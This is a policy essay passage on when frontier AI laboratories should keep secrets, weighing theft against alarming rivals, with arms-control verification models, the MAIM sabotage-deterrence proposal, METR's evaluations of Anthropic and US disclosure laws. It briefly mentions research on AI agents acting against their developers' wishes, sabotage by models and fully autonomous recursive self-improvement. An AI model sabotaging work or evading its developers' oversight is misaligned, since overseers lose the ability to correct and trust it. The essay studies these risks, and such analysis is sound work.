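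The export controls of June 2026 blocked foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but also showed how seriously Washington took the two models. A standing rule for every model above some threshold would reveal less about any particular model. Campaigning for controls can also provoke a reaction. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's angry response to one such appeal in September.

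Controls on chips limit what an alarmed rival can do, an advantage that controls on models lack. In the earlier formula for a rival's speed, if progress depends equally on chips and other effort, halving the rival's computing power cancels a doubling of its effort. Such a control could be worthwhile even if it caused great alarm.

**Duration.** Suppose the laboratory expects the contest to be settled in nine months, and the rival needs four months to turn new money into working chips. If news of the laboratory's lead comes out after the fifth month, those chips will arrive too late to help the rival. The laboratory could then announce its lead, unless it feared sabotage, which takes much less time to arrange. It would still have to guard the weights from the rival and from criminals who could misuse the model long after better ones existed.

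A decoy document that describes a useless training method can waste a thief's time, and the laboratory never has to vouch for it in public. Understating a model's test scores to avoid alarming a rival is much riskier. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines China spreading false information to seem less advanced than it is. He thinks this would be rational for a state that feared sabotage, but destabilising, especially if the United States noticed. A rival that caught the laboratory lying about one model would have little reason to believe its account of the next, even if the laboratory really was only slightly ahead.

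### What inspectors can learn

A leader that wants a rival to believe its account of its own progress may have to let the rival check. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom agree to this. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting state might do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement (the security requirement). Often no level of inspection satisfies both requirements.

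In their model, one state can arm secretly while the other watches. Arming costs *k* in each period and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth *G* more to the cheat than the collapse of the deal would be. The deal saves the two states *S* in total, and the watching state can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. It withdraws the reward if the arming succeeds, which is obvious to everyone, or if the arming fails but monitoring detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the watching state can deter secret arming if

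(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is what the cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose *S* is 2.5, *G* is 10 and *k* is 1. If secret arming has a 20 percent chance of success in each period, monitors need to detect only 25 percent of failed attempts, but if the chance is 30 percent, they need to detect 71 percent. Monitors therefore need to inspect a technology much more closely when a secret effort can succeed quickly.

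AI looks like such a technology, and it is also hard to observe. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and doesn't resemble anything civilian. A data centre is also large, but observers can't tell from its size what its chips are doing.

The history they examine suggests that states prefer limits they can check without inspectors. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany remained weaker, while Britain resisted them because they would have exposed weaknesses in its own forces. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements covered arms that each superpower could monitor by itself. The two superpowers did accept inspections in the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, once they judged that inspections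 would expose fewer other secrets than they had feared in earlier talks.

Iraq is the most relevant case for AI, because the secrets its government kept for one reason caused alarm about something else. It had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence had badly underestimated the nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991. In 2002, relying almost entirely on assumptions, it concluded that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons. Iraq was so good at hiding things that the lack of evidence was not reassuring, and the United States invaded in 2003.

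A laboratory might refuse inspectors only because it feared for its training methods, and a rival could misread the refusal. Whether the two can avoid this depends on which other secrets inspectors would see while checking. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear fuel for bombs with a ban on assembling it into weapons. Inspectors can check the first at a few large plants, but checking the second might require searching many military bases.

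Limits on AI differ in how much inspectors must learn to verify them. Inspectors could count a laboratory's chips and measure its electricity use without seeing any code. To check how the laboratory had used the chips, they would need records of its training runs, which might reveal its research strategy. To confirm that a model lacked some dangerous ability, they might have to question it at length or read the code that trained it, and a dishonest inspector could use the answers or the code to copy the model.

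A limit on computing power therefore creates less risk of theft than a limit on capability, but it weakens as algorithms improve, by a factor of about three a year at the rate given earlier.

Verification is not the only obstacle to an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* pointed out that both sides must first be seriously open to a deal, and doubted that the nuclear powers were. Other scholars blame domestic politics for the rarity of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy mainly because governments refuse the inspections that would prove the other side's compliance. Their explanation is plausible for negotiations that have begun, but it doesn't explain why many never start.

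### *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a way for rivals to restrain each other before they have a treaty. It predicts that states would sabotage a rival that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

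This is the basis of their objection to a secret crash project. A rival that discovered one would see it as a bid for dominance, so the secrecy would cause the alarm it was meant to prevent. If China believed it was about to permanently lose the contest, it might also attack the leader's data centre instead of trying to catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja want developers to protect weights and research ideas, mainly from terrorists and other rogue actors. They don't ask laboratories to keep out the superpowers, so their aim would correspond roughly to RAND's level 3. Aschenbrenner wanted the strictest security to preserve the American lead over China, while Hendrycks and Khoja describe the threat of sabotage as a way to maintain some balance of power.

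The scheme requires each side to see roughly what the other is doing. States would begin by spying on one another and could later add AI-assisted inspections. In principle, an AI inspector could read a laboratory's code, report only whether it broke the agreed rules, and then be erased. If both sides trusted the inspector, this would greatly ease the conflict between transparency and security.

Arnold doubts that rivals can see enough of each other's progress. Chips and data centres are visible, but new algorithms can matter as much and are harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to track. The work is spread across many laboratories, and the United States would find it harder to infiltrate China's than China would to infiltrate American ones. Arnold also noted that the AI tools for verification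 did not yet exist.

He describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Or it might miss a new design that had brought China close. Even a fairly good warning system would often lead to the first mistake. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is about to succeed, and that worrying signs appear 90 percent of the time if it is and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. When the signs appear, the chance that the rival is about to succeed is still only 19 percent, so a state that attacked whenever it saw them would be wrong about four times out of five.

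Arnold also objects that there is a "fine line" between spying to see how far a rival has got and stealing its secrets to get there first. An agent placed well enough to judge a laboratory's progress could probably copy some of its methods, so a leader that tolerates such agents should expect to lose part of its lead.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. They also propose a specific line that no state should cross, intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy. They think this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act.

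They are right that the danger would exist anyway, but under their plan, states would have to act on the observations that Arnold considers unreliable. Recursion is especially hard to observe because the same chips use the same electricity whether a person or an AI chooses the next experiment. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, also objects in *Refining MAIM* that the plan's red lines are unclear and can't be monitored. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the threshold before a rival crosses it.

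At present, a rival may learn most about recursion from the companies' own statements. In June 2026, Anthropic said Mythos was edging closer to "recursive self-improvement", and Chow described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap. That sounds more like a race than the start of a sabotage campaign, although a state preparing sabotage would not announce it.

### Showing restraint

A rival may fear being attacked more than being behind. If so, a leader could admit that it is ahead and try to show that it won't abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could do this if powerful AI enabled it to threaten other countries' survival.

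Their proposals focus on the government, although companies are building the models. They think this matters less than it seems, because foreign officials may not distinguish between the companies and the government. They cite research on China's reaction to AlphaGo, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power. A laboratory's announcement can therefore cause alarm about the government's intentions, which the laboratory doesn't control.

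Patell and Guest explain why the usual advice for making promises credible, which is to back them with something costly, may fail here. If avoiding a war is worth 10 to a restrained United States and 50 to an aggressive one that plans to use its advantage later, the aggressive one would also spend any sum that the restrained one would be willing to spend on reassurance. The rival therefore can't tell from the spending which one it faces.

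The promise would be more convincing with a penalty for breaking it, but the penalty would have to exceed what an aggressive country could gain, and a damaged reputation may not be enough. A government that sincerely wants restraint today may also change its aims once it has overwhelming power, or voters may replace it.

One speculative way to reassure a rival is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. This would weaken security somewhat, because the host's spies would have physical access to machines running American models.

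Patell and Guest also consider guarantees that American AI systems can't, or won't, help to attack other countries. A rival would have to believe both that the guarantee held for every system it knew about and that no others existed. The first is hard to prove if laboratories keep their methods secret to prevent theft. Proving the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. An undisclosed model would undermine the guarantee even if its developer had hidden it for commercial reasons.

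Reassuring a rival can reveal a lead. For example, if the Pentagon promised Congress fuller reports on secret weapons derived from AI, rivals might infer that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest think the benefit would probably outweigh this risk, because the promise would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

They are more hopeful about an uncertain rival, because a government that doubts whether AI can produce such an advantage, or whether the United States would use it, needs less persuading to refrain from war. This gives some support to staying quiet, since an announcement could remove the doubt about what AI can do. But a rival that later discovered a hidden lead might trust American intentions less, so a leader that expects discovery has good reason to start reassuring its rival early.

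All of this assumes that the leader can affect what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that cooperation or deterrence can change a rival's choice. They say that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but that no such certainty exists. They reject the view, common among advocates of racing, that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other chooses. Kokotajlo, who expects rivals to race about as hard as they can regardless, would presumably expect less from reassurance.

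### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not announced any inspections. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Unlike the confidential channel in Ding's model, this one goes directly to the rival, so it is better suited to explaining an accident than to reporting a capability the sender wants to keep secret.

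At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

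The pledge avoids the conflict between transparency and security by requiring no transparency. Neither country has to reveal its training methods or how far ahead or behind it is, which probably made agreement easier. But neither can verify that the other is complying, because satellite images can't show whether an officer approved a strike or merely watched a computer choose the target.

Such talks could still be useful. Patell and Guest call private assurances "cheap talk", but they think regular meetings can show a rival that a government's aims haven't changed and can prepare for stronger commitments. For the laboratory with a 12-month lead, the more modest immediate benefit is that Chinese officials who misread a new data centre or an alarming test result would have someone to ask before deciding how to respond.

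### Secrets that both reasons favour keeping

Both reasons support withholding algorithmic insights, as long as the laboratory doesn't suddenly stop publishing everything else. A paper that explains a better training method reduces the rival's remaining work and also suggests how far the laboratory has got.

Both reasons also support keeping unpatched software flaws secret. Suppose the new model finds 500 of them. A thief who obtained the list could use it immediately, without stealing the model or owning any chips. A foreign government that learned of the list would have reason to fear an attack and might prepare one of its own. The laboratory should show each flaw only to people who can fix it, and can end the secrecy once users have installed the patch.

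Flaws in Chinese products are harder to handle. Reporting them to the manufacturers would show good intentions and answer some of the complaints about China's exclusion from Project Glasswing. But Chinese rules introduced in 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, usually well before most users have installed a fix. If software that Americans use has the same flaw, the laboratory would be wise to have that software fixed before telling the Chinese manufacturer.

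## What each kind of secrecy costs in oversight at home

A laboratory can keep a model's weights on a guarded server and still tell the public exactly what the model can do. But it can't tell the public that it has a large lead without also telling its rivals, so secrecy to avoid alarming them requires keeping the public ignorant too. This is the biggest problem for premise 5 of the argument from alarm, that the delay is worth the harm the secrecy does.

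In the earlier example, keeping quiet about a 12-month lead preserved an average of 0.9 months of it. Suppose the laboratory would spend that time on safety testing, and that each month of testing cuts the chance of a serious accident by half a percentage point. Silence then reduces the chance by 0.45 percentage points. If outside experts who knew about the model would have reduced it by one point, perhaps by spotting a danger the laboratory had missed, silence makes an accident more likely. A laboratory with a low opinion of outside experts could choose numbers that favour silence, but this would mean relying on its own estimate of how useful its critics are.

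Secrecy against theft weakens oversight too. Dividing research into compartments leaves fewer employees who know enough to notice a danger, and software that monitors staff for signs of spying may discourage them from reporting one. Outside scientists can't repeat an experiment if its method is secret. A developer can limit this damage by publishing results without methods, unless the results themselves need to stay secret.

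### Telling a few people in confidence

A laboratory that fears alarming its rivals can safely tell fewer people about its work than one that fears only theft. A senator who has seen a model's test scores can't leak its weights, and probably couldn't describe its training method well enough to help anyone. But the senator could reveal in a single sentence that the laboratory is a year ahead.

Members of Congress can receive classified information without a security clearance, but the government can limit which members it briefs and whom they may consult. In July 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor an attorney. Since he couldn't consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, let alone endorse it. A legislator briefed on an AI laboratory's lead under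 the same rules would probably have just as much trouble evaluating it.

Legislators can also reveal secrets, and the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. This protection covered Senator Mike Gravel in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting.

Specialist evaluators have more expertise and can spend months on the evidence. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It therefore shows evaluators more than it shows the public. Six METR staff work inside Anthropic using the company's equipment and workspace, although Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings,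 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Evaluators who hold secrets become targets for thieves. METR (2026) described a policy in February under which its staff sort sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, but it still had two security incidents this year. In its August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March and run up a large bill. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. Letting evaluators work on a developer's own machines should reduce this danger, because less of the evidence has to leave the developer's systems.

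The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that they are too close socially to the people they assess, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges the social ties and shares a research centre with some laboratory employees. Its November reports nonetheless included findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator who is there by invitation can report a danger but can't order anyone to stop.

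A developer could instead tell everyone after a delay. Under the earlier assumptions, hiding a 12-month lead for three months preserves 1.5 months of it. But such a delay weakens oversight more as research speeds up. If models improve twice as fast, a three-month delay hides as much progress as a six-month delay used to. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that when a model helps build its successor, oversight has to happen during that delay or not at all.

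### The pace of research at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa notes that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

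According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and its best guess was that AI itself was responsible. METR also found no shortage of computing power or data holding the company back.

Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Including the unreleased models rules out that interpretation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up AI R&D by only 15 to 30 percent this year.

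Anthropic had also told the public less than it told METR. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. The private version also gave a central estimate just below 2, but according to Brinsa, the company wrote in it that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

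Anthropic then redacted most of METR's best evidence. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up their work. That supports the earlier inference that the redactions were mainly meant to prevent theft. They included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a competitor could have used to decide where to spend its money.

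The August wording is harder to explain as protection against theft, because reading that a speed-up might exceed a factor of 2 doesn't help anyone train a better model. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid alarming competitors, but it may also have wanted to avoid alarming regulators or the public, or have preferred a cautious summary of an uncertain estimate. Whatever the reason, readers did not get the fuller version until November.

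METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Redactions have done less harm to evaluations of other risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. In it, METR reported that, apart from the redactions it noted, the four participating companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by Anthropic's models, it judged the redactions justified on balance. The speed of research is probably harder to assess in public because much of the evidence for it also shows how to do the research.

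### What Anthropic told its investors

On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it based this judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

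A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States has to file a registration statement describing its business, finances and main risks. Investors can sue if the statement misstates a material fact or leaves out one needed to keep it from misleading them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Anthropic's published safety policy set a threshold, so investors might have taken silence to mean that the company was still below it.

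A listed company has to file quarterly and annual reports and announce certain events, such as a change of chief executive, within four business days. Training a much better model is not one of those events. American law imposes no general duty to publish every important fact, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, though they can sue over half-truths. A listed laboratory could therefore keep quiet about such a model for a while, but it would take a legal risk if it also told investors that progress was slow.

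The law allows much more secrecy against theft than secrecy to avoid alarming rivals. Companies don't have to explain their trade secrets to investors, and they can often black out sensitive terms in the contracts they file. In November, Anthropic disclosed how fast it expected to move but not how it would do so. A company raising money also has a commercial reason to show off its lead, so secrecy to avoid alarming rivals is awkward for one that needs tens of billions of dollars.

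### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

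The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may reasonably insist on deciding which secrets to share, even with a trusted evaluator, and METR's near misses show why. But an evaluator who hears only what management has approved may never learn about a problem that management would like to hide. OpenAI's stated reason fits secrecy against theft, because rules for handling sensitive information are a normal part of good security, but such rules can suppress a warning whatever their purpose.

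California's SB 53 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks at large AI developers if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its work from inside. The evaluators can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreements give staff an approved way to talk to evaluators, within the scope OpenAI has agreed to.

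### What disclosure laws let developers redact

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model they release. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for full reports to regulators and, where necessary, public summaries. All three let developers leave out some information.

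| Rule | Grounds for leaving information out of published documents |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Trade secrets; cybersecurity; public safety; national security; compliance with other laws |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | Public safety; trade secrets; privacy of employees and customers; information that other laws control or make confidential |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Keeping safety and security measures effective; sensitive commercial information |

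Neither New York's AI law nor California's mentions secrecy to keep a rival from speeding up. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's.

A developer might still fit it under another heading. California generally defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The test scores of an unannounced model could meet that definition. "Sensitive commercial information" is even vaguer. A government that feared a race with China might also treat the size of an American lead as a national security matter.

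SB 53 makes this a little harder by requiring a developer to describe what kind of information it has redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The developer must also keep the unredacted version for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer may withhold an alarming test result but can't claim the test went well.

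A developer can hide a lead more simply by not releasing the model. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer makes a new model available to others. Developers send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's emergency services office, but the public has no right to see them. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, and that the early transparency laws don't focus on such research. The federal framework for reviewing models can't fill this gap for the public while the White House keeps it unpublished.

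### Kokotajlo and Ball's proposals

In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed broader disclosure in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, an article for *Time*. They were an unusual pair. Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed, while Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, had opposed it. They recommended four things:

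1. A laboratory should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability in a model, even if it has not released the model.
2. It should publish the goals and rules it trains its models to follow.
3. It should publish its case for believing that its models are safe, along with the risks it sees.
4. The law should protect employees who report dangers.

Only the first of the four directly conflicts with secrecy meant to avoid alarming rivals, because a competitor would learn of each advance as soon as the public did. Kokotajlo accepts this because he expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway. None of the four requires a laboratory to publish weights or training methods, although a detailed safety case might reveal something about both.

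Legislators have done the most on the other three. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and requires a published safety framework, and several companies have voluntarily published the rules they train their models to follow. No American law yet requires a company to announce a capability when it first appears. Someone who doubts that rivals are working at full effort could still accept a weaker requirement, under which the laboratory tells officials immediately and the public after a fixed delay.

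### Rapid progress in secret

The proposal matters most if AI begins to do most AI research. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could then advance very quickly using models that nobody outside had seen. Governments might not notice until the company was far more powerful than they expected.

A large secret project normally leaks because so many people have to know about it. With AI agents, fewer people might need to know, since a small team could direct thousands of agents. An agent has no friends outside work to confide in and no lawyer to consult, and the company can record everything it does and erase its memory afterwards. Satellites wouldn't reveal the shift to agents either. An employee who did raise the alarm might struggle to persuade anyone, because people have heard many exaggerated claims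 about AI.

The main obstacle is money, because a company has to keep paying for its chips and investors usually want to see products and growth. It could keep its best models for itself and sell older ones, but customers would eventually leave if competitors offered something better. A sudden drop in hiring or a large transfer of staff to other work would also look odd. Foreign intelligence services have many more ways of finding out than the public does, so the company's fellow citizens might be the people least likely to know.

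AI companies still need their researchers. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training at Anthropic. But the researchers METR interviewed described "signs of life". That is a reason to set disclosure rules while hundreds of employees can still tell whether a company is following them.

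### Kantrowitz's case for openness

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy weakens the country that practises it. By openness he meant public access to the information needed to make public decisions. If he is right, secrecy may reduce the lead it is supposed to protect, in addition to harming democracy.

Kantrowitz thought secret projects suffered because outsiders couldn't correct their mistakes. When insiders disagree about a technical question, neither side can appeal to an independent expert, so the side with more influence tends to win. This does the most damage to ambitious projects, which usually try several wrong approaches early on. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption, and he expected the bad habits to spread to later projects.

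He conceded that secrecy could work for a short time, because scientists from an open society bring good habits when an emergency forces them to work in secret, and those habits take a while to decay. This would explain the Manhattan Project's success, but it also makes his theory harder to test, since he can attribute any quick success to earlier openness.

He offered few examples, and some organisations seem to have resisted the decay. By the mid-1970s, the National Security Agency had been secretive for more than 20 years, yet it knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers that academic researchers didn't publish until around 1990. Private companies also develop products in secret without obvious decay, perhaps because customers eventually expose their mistakes.

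But secrecy can fail premise 5 without getting steadily worse. Secrecy that preserves 0.9 months of a 12-month lead isn't worthwhile if it slows the leader's own work by more than 7.5 percent over a year. Kantrowitz's argument about expert criticism also applies to secrecy against theft, because outsiders often can't correct a method they haven't seen. His argument about public decisions applies mainly to secrecy against alarm, because voters need to know what AI can do and how fast it is changing but don't need the weights.

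### When disclosure does harm

Supporters of secrecy can reply that even a bare statement of capability sometimes helps the wrong people. A rumour about Navier–Stokes was enough to set OpenAI racing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considered the danger of accelerating others as one possible reason Anthropic had held back a model that its August report revealed.

People who want to misuse AI may learn even more from a laboratory's disclosures than competitors do, because competitors are already looking for the next advance. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only after its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easily people could make them. Even warnings that contained no recipe had drawn the group's attention to these weapons. Similarly, a laboratory's announcement that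 its model can help design a pathogen may give criminals a reason to try that model first.

This is a good argument for testing safeguards before making such an announcement and for leaving out details of how to get around them. It is a weaker argument for saying nothing for long, because hospitals and vaccine makers can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of, and another laboratory may release a similar model with fewer safeguards a few months later. Al-Qaeda's biological programme also achieved very little, partly because the group lacked the skills to carry it out. An AI model that supplied those skills would increase the danger of both giving a public warning and withholding it.
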